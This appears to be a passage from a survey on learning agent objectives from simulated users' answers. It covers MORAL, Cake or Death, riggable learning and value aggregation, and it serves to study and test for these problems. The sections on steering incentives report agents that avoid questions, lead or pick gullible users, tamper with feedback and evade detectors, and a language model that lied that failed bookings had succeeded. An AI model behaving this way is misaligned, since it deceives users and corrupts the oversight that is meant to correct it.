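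The simulated user had a target ratio of deliveries, people helped and tiles cleaned, such as 3:1:1. It preferred the trajectory whose ratio was closer to the target, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of proportions differs from another. The agent received 25 answers for each target, and the targets covered every combination of priorities from 1 to 3. Most of the resulting policies came close to their targets, and most were not dominated by another policy. The agent broke more vases when deliveries had a high priority, which is expected because the delivery reward ignores vases.

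This simulated user judges proportions and ignores amounts. With a target of 3:1:1, it prefers a trajectory with three deliveries, one person helped and one tile cleaned to one with eight deliveries, four people helped and four tiles cleaned, although the second is better on every count. No weighted sum of the counts with positive weights would give that answer. The experiment therefore avoids the inverse crime of using one formula for both the user and the agent, and MORAL's success shows that it can tolerate some error in its model of how the user answers. But a close match to the target ratio doesn't show that the agent did much good in total.

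Peschl and colleagues also tested the selection rule in Delivery. Policies trained with selected questions moved closer to the targets as the number of questions grew. Random questions helped less, and 50 of them gave worse results than 25, probably because the agent draws its pairs from its current behaviour, and two random trajectories from one policy often involve similar trade-offs.

They then replaced some of the 50 answers with random ones. Replacing 10% sharply increased the distance from the target, and further replacements had a smaller effect. Even with 30% random answers, selected questions gave slightly better results than randomly chosen questions with error-free answers. A random answer to a two-way comparison is right half the time, so about 15% of the answers were wrong in that case. The errors were also independent of the question, which makes them easier to average out.

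In a test of hostile answers, the simulated user always preferred the trajectory that broke more vases. The agent used only the two rewards learned from demonstrations, without the delivery reward. After 25 such answers, the agent broke fewer vases than at the start. Both groups of demonstrators had avoided vases, so both learned rewards penalised breaking them, and so did any mixture of the two with positive weights.

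This protection depends on every learned reward being safe. Including the delivery reward would weaken it, because a hostile user could push the agent towards a reward that ignores vases. The protection also prevents legitimate corrections. If all the demonstrators share a bad habit, a user can't remove it by answering comparisons.

### Whether the comparison was fair

The difference between 25 and 1,000 answers overstates the advantage of learning weights. In Emergency, MORAL also had 50 demonstrations of an agent that saved as many people as possible, and the true reward for using the extinguisher. It used its 25 answers only to weight the two rewards against each other. The single reward model had to learn from comparisons that people and fire mattered. Peschl and colleagues gave it more answers to compensate, but there is no agreed way to work out how many answers equal one demonstration.

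The comparison in Delivery has a different weakness. The single reward model received 5,000 answers but had no demonstrations from which to learn about vases, so Peschl and colleagues gave it a different simulated user, which preferred trajectories whose totals were closer to MORAL's average results. With MORAL's own performance as the target, the single reward model could at best match it. It roughly followed the priorities but didn't reach Pareto-optimal policies. When helping or cleaning was the top priority, it also didn't learn to avoid vases, perhaps because its questions seldom included trajectories with few broken vases.

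A fairer baseline would train the single reward model on the same demonstrations before it receives any answers. Peschl and colleagues note that earlier work has done this. Their results do support the claim that a few dozen answers can be enough to balance objectives once the agent has a good reward for each.

Getting those rewards may be the harder part. Peschl and colleagues found that performance dropped when they trained a new agent on a reward learned from demonstrations. This suggests that the reward was reliable mainly in situations visited by the agent that had imitated those demonstrations.

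### Where an answer takes effect

Updating the weights is one of several ways to use an answer. The alternatives differ in what the designer has to prepare and how widely a single answer applies.

| What the answer changes | What has to exist first | Where the answer applies | Retraining needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A reward for every objective | Wherever those objectives conflict | Yes, unless the agent has already trained for many weights |
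| Reward model | Varied behaviour to compare | Wherever the model generalises | Yes |
| Stored choice | A menu of learned actions | The context the user specified | No |
| Policy in use | A set of trained policies | All later behaviour | No |
| Limits on the search | Several policies still in training | Every policy trained afterwards | Training continues |

Answers that only adjust the weights on existing objectives can't add a missing one. If no reward measures noise, a user who keeps rejecting noisy behaviour will shift the other weights in misleading ways. A new reward model can learn about noise even if nobody listed it as an objective, but it needs many more answers.

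Reward models can also keep the objectives separate. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) train a model that outputs a reward vector. Each question comes with a set of weights, as in "Which clip is better if safety counts for 70% and speed for 30%?" The same pair of clips can get different answers under different weights, which helps the model separate the objectives. Adikari and colleagues use the same format. They draw the weights at random around each teacher's own priorities, because answers under a single set of weights reveal only one combination of the rewards.

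A scripted teacher can answer such questions exactly. A person would have to judge by percentages that aren't their own, which seems at least as hard as stating weights in advance. Mu and colleagues report that in standard tests their agent performed about as well as one trained on the true reward, and that it performed better in an energy-management task and a driving task. Because the true reward determines the final score, any advantage must come from the learned reward being easier to train on, not from a better understanding of the user's values.

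Drago and colleagues ask for less, just one of their four replies and no weights. They show how little such replies can reveal, even with unlimited data. With two objectives, the agent can at best recover the rewards but not which reward belongs to which objective, so it might learn that two values conflict but not which one is safety. The guarantees are weaker for three objectives, and there are none for more than three. Someone would have to label the objectives before a user could ask for more of a particular one.

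An agent that already has a set of trained policies can respond to feedback by switching between them. In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) propose an agent that starts with a default policy, watches the user's reactions, including facial expressions, and switches to a policy that should suit them better. The user doesn't have to answer questions, and the agent doesn't need retraining. But a facial expression is harder to interpret than an answer to a comparison question, and the agent gets the signal only after it has behaved badly. Harland and colleagues acknowledge that a correction may come too late to undo the harm. They don't test the design in the paper.

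Answers can also limit which policies the agent goes on training. Zeng (2025), in *Learning a Policy from User Preferences*, a master's thesis, adapts a method that trains a population of policies with different weights. After each round, the user picks a favourite. If its result on an objective is z, only policies that achieve at least

z − δ · √|z|

on every objective can continue, where δ sets the leeway. With δ = 0.5 and a favourite that scores (16, 9), the limits are 14 and 7.5. As the favourites improve, the limits rise and the search narrows.

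Zeng tested this on a simulated car that has to climb a hill and a simulated running robot. Each task had three target results, and the simulated user always picked the policy closest to the target. The table shows how many of five runs reached the target within the allowed number of steps.

| Task and target | With the user's choices | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Car, balanced | 5 | 5 |
| Car, mainly speed | 5 | 0 |
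| Car, mainly fuel | 5 | 3 |
| Robot, balanced | 3 | 5 |
| Robot, mainly speed | 1 | 4 |
| Robot, mainly low effort | 5 | 1 |

The choices helped when the target strongly favoured one objective, except for the fast robot. Balanced policies were easier to reach without limits, because training could approach them from either side. In the harder robot task, the search often got stuck and the simulated user kept picking the same policy. In a separate test, the limits once excluded every policy in the population. Zeng points out that a person might notice the lack of progress and choose differently, and suggests loosening the limits when improvement stalls.

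### Why old value estimates go stale

New weights, like a stored choice, can make old value estimates inaccurate, because those estimates are based on later actions that the agent may no longer take.

Suppose the agent can go right and earn (2, 2), or go left and then choose between (5, 0) and (0, 5). Under weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it goes left and takes (5, 0), so it records (5, 0) as the value of going left. The user's answers then reverse the weights to 0.2 and 0.8. Using its old records, the agent values left at 1 and right at 2, so it goes right. But going left and then taking (0, 5) would be worth 4. The agent makes the wrong choice even though it has the right weights and a separate estimate for each objective.

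To correct this, the agent has to relearn its estimates under the new weights or learn in advance for many weights. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019) takes the second approach, using a neural network that receives the weights as an extra input. The network trains on each stored step of experience under several randomly drawn sets of weights. After the user answers, the agent enters the new weights and gets estimates that assume it will act according to those weights. Mu and colleagues build on this method. The network has more to learn, and its estimates may be poor for weights that training rarely covered.

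Mu and colleagues recompute the stored rewards when the reward model changes, as LEMUR does. When the reward vectors are known and only the weights change, the agent only has to add up the stored rewards with the new weights.

MORAL avoids outdated stored rewards by collecting fresh experience for each round of training. But the policy starts from behaviour it learned under the previous weights, which determines which trajectories it can show the user. If early answers push the agent to stop helping people, later questions may contain no example of helping, so the user would have no way to choose it. Peschl and colleagues reward varied behaviour to reduce this risk, and suggest using a separate policy that explores only to find good questions.

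### Preferences that no weights can express

MORAL represents everything it learns from the user as a weighted sum. The delivery firm described earlier cares about its worse-served client and has three schedules, (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). It says it prefers (4, 4) to each of the other two. Preferring (4, 4) to (10, 0) requires a first weight below 0.4, and preferring it to (0, 10) requires one above 0.6, so no weight fits both answers.

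The Bayesian update makes the agent more confident without revealing the contradiction. If the first weight is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, the two answers raise the probability that it is 0.5 from 0.33 to about 0.70. At that weight, (10, 0) and (0, 10) score 5 each and (4, 4) scores 4, so the agent chooses one of the two schedules the firm has just rejected. Repeating the questions would only increase its confidence.

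A designer can detect this by checking how well the best weight predicts the answers. In the example, a weight of 0.5 gives this pair of answers a probability of 0.07, while random guessing would give it 0.25. If the best weights predict worse than chance, the user's preferences probably don't fit a weighted sum.

A non-linear formula complicates training. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that it breaks the assumption that rewards add up over time. For the firm, another delivery to the first client is worth something only if the second client is ahead. The agent therefore needs the running totals in its state, which gives it many more states to learn about.

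The designer also has to decide whether to apply the formula before or after averaging over the possible outcomes. Suppose the firm tosses a coin to choose between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Each client gets five deliveries on average, so applying the formula to the averages gives 5, which ranks the coin toss above (4, 4). But after any single toss, one client has nothing, so applying the formula to each outcome first gives 0, which ranks the coin toss below (4, 4). With a weighted sum, the order makes no difference.

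In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) argue that some decisions need the formula at several time scales at once. In their example, three workers with skills of 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2 share three tasks with toxicities of 70, 25 and 10. A worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by (1 − the worker's skill), plus random variation. The worker's score is close to 1 when the dose is well below a limit and close to 0 when it is well above. The limit is 25 for a day and 400 for a 30-day month.

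Leaving out the random variation, two fixed schedules compare as follows:

| Who does the most toxic task | Daily doses | Total score, daily limit | Total score, monthly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most skilled worker | 17.5, 10 and 8 | 2.98 | 1.92 |
| The least skilled worker | 56, 6.25 and 4 | 2.00 | 1.98 |

The first schedule scores clearly better under the daily formula. The second scores slightly better under the monthly formula, even though it gives the least skilled worker 1,680 in a month, more than four times the limit. The first schedule also puts the most skilled worker over the monthly limit, at 525, and the formula rates 525 as almost as bad as 1,680 because its curve flattens out above the limit. Few employers would defend that rating. Before writing such a formula into a simulated user, a designer should check which options score best in extreme cases.

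In this example, if the agent shows the user only single days to compare, it will learn about the daily limit but not the monthly one, however many questions it asks. The clips have to be long enough to show the harm the user cares about, or the user has to see running totals.

Other work tries to make non-linear preferences easier to learn and act on. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), users set and adjust bounds on the objectives, which can express a minimum standard that no weight captures. The simulated users adjust their bounds by fixed rules, but according to the paper, people would probably be more flexible. *gTLO* (2022) extends the use of one network for many preferences to a non-linear case. In his thesis, Deschamps transfers what an agent has learned under one non-linear formula to similar ones. For users who care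 about every outcome, he also develops a representation whose size grows with the square of the number of objectives instead of exponentially.

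## Why an agent may avoid a question or seek a convenient answer

If an agent's reward depends on what it learns about the user's values, some answers leave it with an easier task than others. Even when the user is honest, the agent can earn more reward by avoiding a question or by asking it in a way that leads to a convenient answer. The MORAL tests covered a different danger, in which the user steered the agent with hostile answers.

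### Cake or Death

In Stuart Armstrong's Cake or Death problem, named after an Eddie Izzard sketch, an agent doesn't know whether it is right to bake people cakes or to kill them, and it considers both equally likely. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Each cake or death is worth 1 if that option is right and nothing otherwise. The agent can first ask its programmer without penalty, and it will fully accept the answer.

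In Armstrong's first version, the agent judges its future acts by its present values. At even odds, one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. If the agent asks, it expects to bake the cake half the time and cause the deaths half the time, so asking scores (0.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 1. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths and scores 1.5, so it chooses not to ask.

The mistake lies in one term of the formula for the value of an action a:

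value(a) = Σ P(w | e,a) · Σ u(w) · P(u is right | w)

The first sum runs over the worlds w the agent might end up in, given its evidence e, and the second runs over the candidate values u. The faulty agent replaces the last term with P(u is right | e,a), which doesn't depend on w and stays at 0.5 whatever the programmer says. With the correct term, a cake counts for 1 in the world where the programmer said "cake", and three deaths count for 3 in the world where the programmer said "death". Asking is therefore worth (1 + 3) / 2 = 2, so the agent asks.

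In training code, a designer can easily make the mistake of scoring a whole episode with the weights the agent had at the start. If asking is an action within that episode, the agent will learn to avoid questions that might change those weights.

### When the agent can predict the answer

The corrected formula fails in another way if the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake" but keeps its even odds until it hears the answer. Asking leads to one cake, worth 1. Without an answer, the agent still values three deaths at 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. If the options were three cakes or one death instead, asking would be worth 3, and Armstrong notes that the agent would sacrifice some utility to have "cake" confirmed.

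The agent may avoid asking even if it isn't certain of the answer. If it expects "cake" with probability q, asking is worth q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q, which is less than 1.5 when q exceeds 0.75.

Armstrong's remedy comes from a property of ordinary evidence. For any hypothesis h and any observation o that may or may not occur, Bayes' rule gives

P(h | o) · P(o) + P(h | not o) · P(not o) = P(h)

An observation can move the probability a long way, but the average over the possible observations is the probability the agent has now. Someone who is sure that tomorrow's news will convince them should already be convinced. Armstrong asks the same of values. For every value u and every action a,

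E[P(u is right | a)] = P(u is right)

In words, no action may change the expected probability that a value is correct. Armstrong calls this "conservation of expected ethics". The agent above violates this condition because it gives cake a probability of 0.5 but expects that probability to be q after it asks.

To comply, the agent must move to q immediately. Without asking, it can then bake the cake for an expected value of q or cause the deaths for 3(1 − q), whichever is higher. Asking still gives 3 − 2q, which is higher than not asking by q when q is below 0.75 and by 3 − 3q above that. At q = 1, asking and not asking are both worth 1, so the agent gains nothing by staying ignorant.

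### "The moral option is the hard one"

The condition covers each value on its own, but an agent can also learn something that links values to facts. In Armstrong's counterexample, the agent can produce either three of one thing or one of the other, and it will find out which thing is the easy one before it acts. With even odds on which thing is morally valuable, it plans to produce three of the easy thing, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Then it learns that a reliable source would tell it "the moral value is the hard one". If it asked, it would produce one of the hard thing, worth only 1, so it avoids the source.

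The condition doesn't rule this out. Cake and death are interchangeable in the example, so the probability that cake is right averages 0.5 whether or not the agent listens. What changes is the probability given a fact. If cake turns out to be easy, an agent that listened gives it a probability of 0, and one that didn't still gives it 0.5. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact h:

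E[P(u is right | h,a)] = P(u is right | h)

An agent that meets this requirement and can predict the message already knows that the easy option is wrong, so it will produce the hard option whether or not it listens to the message.

Simulated users can easily create this link by accident. For example, an engineer might represent fairness by writing a user who favours whichever value is doing worst. Such a user tends to pick the option that is hardest to improve, and an agent can learn this pattern even if the user favours each value equally often overall.

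Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that satisfies the stronger condition and suspected that the condition might be too strong to be useful. The same paper offers an alternative that compensates the agent when its values change. When the agent switches from values u to values v, the designer subtracts what the agent expects to earn under v and adds what it would have expected under u. If the agent foresees "cake", asking becomes worth 1 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5, the same as not asking. But this only makes the agent indifferent between the two, and as Abel and colleagues point out, it has no motive to learn what is right. Any penalty for asking would stop it from asking.

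### Treating the right values as a fixed fact

Abel and colleagues treated the right values in the Burning Room as a hidden part of the state. Applying the same approach to Cake or Death gives expected values of 2 for asking first, 1.5 for causing the deaths immediately and 0.5 for baking immediately.

The agent can't make its task easier by avoiding information, because what is right doesn't depend on what it knows. It also can't predict the user's answer without predicting what is right, because the answer is determined by the hidden fact about what is right. A reader's comment under *cake or death* makes the similar point that the second problem seems to go away if a "world" includes what the programmer would say if asked, as well as what happens.

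This protection depends on how the agent models the user's answers. Abel and colleagues assume that the answer always matches the hidden fact. If answers are instead wrong at random with a known probability ε, following the answer is worth 2(1 − ε), which is still more than 1.5 if ε is below one quarter.

Answers the agent can influence are more dangerous. Suppose a leading question gets the answer "death" nine times in ten, regardless of which answer is right, and the training program takes every answer as true. The program will credit this question with 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8, compared with 2 for a neutral one, so trial and error favours the leading question. But the leading question is worth only 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 = 1.4 when measured by the hidden values, which is worse than not asking.

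### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) turn these conditions into properties of the learning process. They define a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R, given the complete history h of the agent's actions and observations.

A process is unriggable if the average reward function the agent ends up with is the same for every policy π it might follow. In symbols, the sum

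Σ P(h | π) · Σ P(R | h) · R

doesn't depend on π, and this holds from any point in the history onwards. Otherwise, the process is riggable. A process is uninfluenceable if some fact about the environment, μ, sets the probabilities of the reward functions, and the history matters only as evidence about μ:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer. The process is riggable if the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", because the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask. If both parents are sure to give the same answer, the process is uninfluenceable, since the child learns that answer whichever parent it asks.

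A third case lies between these two. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the odds are even whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent determines the outcome, so the process is influenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Conversely, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same best behaviour. Their main result on riggable processes is that a process is riggable exactly when, after some relabelling, the agent can accept a loss under every reward function it is considering. A relabelling swaps the reward functions but leaves the rest of the process unchanged.

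For example, suppose the reward is 10 for banking and 1 for medicine, and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 in either career. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent asks the mother and gets 9 instead of 1, even though asking her leaves it worse off in both careers.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid. Money, worth 10 to a banker, lies one square north of the start, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, lies one square south. The father is one square west, the mother is two squares east, and each move reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that asks nobody treats both careers as equally likely to be right. The researchers took the mother's answer as correct, so they could compare the reward the agent assigns itself with the reward it actually earns.

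| What the parents will say | What the agent learns to do | Reward it credits itself with | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
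| The same as each other, either career equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent can predict the mother's answer, but the answer doesn't count until the agent walks over and hears it. In the second row, the agent can predict an unwelcome answer and avoids hearing it, as in Cake or Death.

The last column shows the proposed fix, in which the agent's target is the reward function it would have learned under a fixed default policy, here walking straight to the mother. The agent's actual choices can't change this target. Armstrong and colleagues compare this with telling an agent to follow the instructions that would have been in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but it would learn nothing from it about what the envelope would have contained.

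It is hard to establish how a person would have answered without the agent's influence. If the user is simulated, a designer can run a separate copy, ask it a fixed list of neutrally worded questions, and use those answers to set the reward. The agent's own questions can then help it predict the reward but not change it. But the designer has to choose the list in advance, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

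### What the definitions leave out

An unriggable process can still go wrong. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides which side a chess program plays, and the program is rewarded for winning with that side. Before the toss, the program can reverse the reward. Each colour still has a one-half probability of being the rewarded one, so the process is unriggable, but the program reverses the reward because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. By their theorem, some uninfluenceable process would produce the same behaviour. The definitions therefore rule out one kind of steering but don't guarantee that the agent learns the right values.

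A reader makes a related objection in a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's post explaining the paper. Suppose one possible reward measures how much the user smiles, and the agent can't change the probability that this is the right reward. The learning process is unriggable, but the agent still has a strong incentive to drug the user. The same applies to objectives such as user satisfaction, which the agent can raise by manipulating the user.

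Whether a process is unriggable can also depend on what the agent doesn't know. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* argues that processes that are unriggable but not uninfluenceable are unstable, and generally become riggable if the agent can gain extra information. In the career example, a sibling might reveal that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child then no longer faces even odds and can choose the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

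In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah attributes the problem to training the agent but not the rule that interprets the evidence. A robot that finds apples easier to grasp than bananas might throw the bananas away, watch Alice eat an apple, and "infer" that she likes apples. Shah suggests using an assistance game, in which the agent maximises its expected reward under fixed initial beliefs about the person, so it gets more reward by interpreting the evidence well. Abel and colleagues take a similar approach, and Shah gives the same kind of warning, that bad things can happen if the initial beliefs or the update rule are wrong.

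### Which training designs create the incentive

An agent has a reason to steer only if its training reward can rise when the answers change.

| What training rewards | Resulting incentive |
|---|---|
| Results judged by the values held before asking | To avoid answers that would change those values |
| Results judged by whatever values the answers leave | To avoid hard values and obtain easy ones |
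| The user's approval | To influence the user |
| Results under the current weights, with a separate fixed rule choosing the questions | None through later answers |
| Results under fixed hidden values, with a correct answer model | None |

MORAL fits the fourth row because its policy is not rewarded for the weights it will have after the next answer. QSOM-MORL also has no incentive to avoid a question or seek a convenient answer, because it asks whenever no action meets the user's thresholds, and its estimates no longer change at that stage. If a designer made asking an action that either system learns to choose, that system would move to the first or second row unless the scoring also changed.

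An agent may avoid further questions if it must permanently accept a value once it reaches a set level of confidence. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an agent that will obey whichever of two guards it is 99% sure tells the truth. It is already 98% sure about one guard, who will probably say "cake". Death is much easier to deliver, so the agent does best to stop investigating, because more evidence could oblige it to obey that guard.

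The third row has the most direct experimental evidence. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error. In therapy-like conversations where only 2% of users approved of harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while behaving appropriately with the rest. The experiments involved no real people, and the researchers acknowledge that some simulated reactions were unrealistic, but the results show that a model can learn to identify a small group of exploitable users through ordinary training.

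Users can also change their values in response to the agent, unlike a program with fixed hidden values. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a user who initially rates conspiracy content at −100 but rates it at 100 after being drawn in. If the agent's reward at each step is the user's current rating, the best policy over more than two steps is to draw the user in. Scoring everything by the user's initial values avoids this but locks in whatever the user wanted at the start, even an unhealthy habit. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, and each either allowed undesirable influence or made the agent too cautious to be practical. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows preferences to change between rounds, but not in response to earlier rounds, and proves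 that learning has fundamental limits without that restriction.

One design removes part of the incentive even when the agent can corrupt its feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) has the agent draw two actions independently from its policy. The agent carries out one, asks the user about the other, and learns only from that answer. Suppose the user rates honest work at 1 and pressing a button at −1, and pressing the button adds 5 to the next rating. An agent that asks about the action it takes receives 4 for the button and 1 for work. An agent that draws the two actions independently, and presses the button in a fraction p of cases, receives on average −1 + 5p for the button and 1 + 5p for work, so work rates higher whatever p is.

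In a simulated 3D task, an agent trained in the standard way tampered with its feedback in 78% of episodes. Agents that learned from approval of their current action tampered in 18% or 26% of episodes, depending on the algorithm, and the decoupled versions did so in 6% or 12%. An agent whose feedback couldn't be corrupted still disturbed the equipment in 6% of episodes, so the best decoupled result was probably close to the accidental rate. However, the decoupled method assumes that tampering raises every rating by the same amount, and a leading question that favours one option breaks this assumption.

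Trained agents can find ways around penalties and filters. Uesato and colleagues built a detector that caught all tampering by an agent it hadn't seen before, but an agent trained against it still tampered in 84% of episodes, often undetected. When Williams and colleagues filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, a booking assistant stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of booking.

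*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) takes a different approach to agents that resist changes to their goals. The agent can refuse a change without penalty. Its reward for each action is what that action would be worth if it refused the change, plus a small bonus if it accepts. The agent considers only this immediate reward, so it has no reason to prevent a change or provoke one. Applied to questions, this method would stop an agent from dodging an answer, but it wouldn't give the agent a reason to ask.

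### Testing a simulated setup

An agent may ask less often because the answer has become less useful, so a change in its question rate doesn't prove that it is steering toward convenient answers. A good test uses cases where usefulness gives the agent a reason to ask and convenience gives it a reason not to, or the reverse.

Cake or Death provides an example. The table gives the value of asking and of not asking for two agents that expect the answer "cake" with probability 0.9. One has already updated on this forecast, and the other keeps even odds until it hears the answer.

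| Available acts | Updates on the forecast: ask / don't ask | Keeps even odds: ask / don't ask |
|---|---|---|
| One cake or three deaths | 1.2 / 0.9 | 1.2 / 1.5 |
| Three cakes or one death | 2.8 / 2.7 | 2.8 / 1.5 |

With a penalty of 0.2 per question, the first agent asks only when cake is the hard option, and the second asks only when cake is the easy one. In the energy example, the designer could fix the hidden values, let the agent learn roughly what the user will say, and then scale the reward attached to each answer up or down. The designer should calculate how this scaling would change how often a sound agent asks, and compare that with what the trained agent does.

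A separate test is needed to check whether the agent steers the user through wording. The agent can choose between a neutral and a leading form of the same question, and the designer varies which answer earns more reward. If the agent's use of the leading form depends on which answer earns more, it is steering. Armstrong lists other ways to steer, such as asking when the respondent is tired, using ambiguous terms, and choosing hypothetical cases that bring out the desired reaction. The order of the options in a comparison can also steer the answer. The B-Pref oracle picks the second clip in a tie, so an agent that controls the order can decide every tie.

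To test how an agent chooses which user to ask, the designer can start with two simulated users who have the same hidden values and carry the same penalty for asking. The agent should have no preference between them. The designer then makes one user agree with whatever the question suggests, and later switches the two users' roles. If the agent keeps choosing whichever user is agreeable, especially when the convenient answer is wrong, it has learned to choose users for their convenient answers.

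Evaluations need to report results separately for each type of user. If 2% of users are suggestible and the agent exploits all of them, the overall rate of bad conversations is still only 2%. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the behaviour their models had learned. They could expose it by testing a model on two versions of the same user that differed only in traits suggesting gullibility.

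Two further checks use information that only the designer has. The first puts the user's answer directly into the agent's observations. A sound agent acts on it without asking, whereas the agents on the career grid would still make the trip to the mother or carry on as if they didn't know the answer. The second scores every run twice, by the reward the agent has learned and by the hidden values. In the second row of the career table, the agent scores 4.9 by its learned reward but −0.1 by the hidden values, a problem that its own score alone would not show.

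The simulated user must also have the weakness being tested. If it answers by a fixed rule that compares two totals, it gives the same answer however the agent phrases the question, so training against it can't show whether the agent would lead a person toward a particular answer. The designer has to give the simulated user a known sensitivity to wording, timing or flattery, and leave that sensitivity out of the agent's answer model.

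## Learning from simulated users who disagree

Two users can answer honestly and still disagree because one cares more about comfort and the other about pollution. Even if an agent learned each user's values perfectly, that wouldn't determine whose values it should act on, so the designer has to decide.

The designer's simplest choice is to follow one user, as MORAL does. It learns rewards from several groups of demonstrators but weights those rewards using a single user's answers. The designer can also average the users' values, train a separate policy for each group of like-minded users, or train one policy under a rule of fairness or voting. Separate policies suit things that each person owns, such as a heating controller. A traffic light needs one policy for everyone who uses it, so the designer has to combine their values.

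### What averaging does

A simulator used by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues shows how averaging people's value weights can go wrong. Its firefighter serves two values, professionalism (following good practice) and proximity (saving lives above all else). The table gives the simulator's immediate rewards for four actions in a severe fire, when people are inside, the equipment is ready and the firefighter knows little about the building. The last three columns score each action using the weights of two invented groups and the average of those weights.

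| Action | Professionalism | Proximity | Group 1 (0.9, 0.1) | Group 2 (0.1, 0.9) | Average (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn about the building | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.85 | −0.35 | 0.25 |
| Contain the fire | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Attack the fire aggressively | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Evacuate people | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

Under the average weights, the agent attacks the fire, which is group 1's third choice and group 2's second. This is also the only one of the four actions that injures the firefighter in this situation. Still, one argument for averaging is that someone who didn't know which group they would belong to might well pick the action with the highest average score.

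Designers often average users' preferences unintentionally by training a single reward model on everybody's answers, which gives a different result from averaging their weights. The two groups rank the four actions in opposite orders, so if they are equally large and never make mistakes, every action wins half of its comparisons and the model learns that all four are equally good. If group 1 makes up 60% of users, its favourite in each pair wins 60% of the time. The model then learns group 1's ranking, and the agent stops to learn about the building. Averaging the same users' weights gives 0.58 and 0.42, which still favours attacking the fire. A comparison records which option a user prefers but not how strongly, so pooling comparisons works like a majority vote.

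Adikari and colleagues avoid pooling by training a separate reward model for each teacher, with no shared parameters. Their system, LEMUR, then trains a set of policies that give the teachers different weights. On four simulated control tasks, LEMUR came closer than the baselines to matching an agent trained on the true rewards, on both objectives at once. But the people affected still have to pick a policy from the set, and each teacher has to answer enough questions to train a whole reward model.

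### A shared meaning and separate weights

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues reduce that burden by separating what a value means from how much it matters. They assume that people in a society nearly agree on what counts as professional, for example, and differ mainly in how much weight they give professionalism. Everyone's answers can then train a single reward vector, and the agent only has to learn separate weights for each group.

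For each pair of trajectories, the agent asks a user which one better serves each value and which one is better overall, so two values require three judgements per pair. Users always answer from their own priorities, whereas Mu and colleagues ask for judgements under weights that may not match any user's priorities.

Three measures describe the result. All of them use discordance, which is the share of trajectory pairs that two rankings order differently.

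- Coherence is 1 minus the average discordance between the shared ranking for a value and each user's own ranking for that value.
- Representativeness is 1 minus the average discordance between each user's overall ranking and the ranking of that user's group.
- Conciseness is the discordance between the two most similar groups.

Suppose three users disagree with their groups on 0, 5 and 10 pairs out of 100. Representativeness is then 0.95. Giving every user a separate group could raise it to 1, but some groups would be near-copies of each other, and conciseness would fall towards 0. The method therefore looks for the most coherent meanings first and then minimises

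(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness)

This ratio gives much more weight to representativeness than to conciseness. If representativeness is 0.95 and conciseness is 0.05, the ratio is 0.048. Raising representativeness to 0.97 lowers it to 0.029, while doubling conciseness lowers it only to 0.045.

The algorithm, called SVSL-P, works as follows in the firefighter simulator:

1. It fits a reward vector and a first set of groups to a fixed collection of answers, until coherence and representativeness both reach 0.85.
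2. The agent acts for 500 steps, using the weights of groups drawn at random.
3. The program picks 11 users at random and asks each of them about 300 pairs of trajectories from the agent's experience.
4. It moves each user to the group whose weights best predict that user's answers, and merges groups whose weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value.
5. It adjusts the reward vector and the groups' weights to fit the answers better. Errors about single values carry an extra penalty, so that the weights don't make up for a badly learned meaning.
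6. It recomputes the stored rewards and returns to step 2.

Throughout steps 2 to 6, the agent trains one network for all the groups, and the designer gets a group's policy by entering that group's weights.

### Results in two simulated societies

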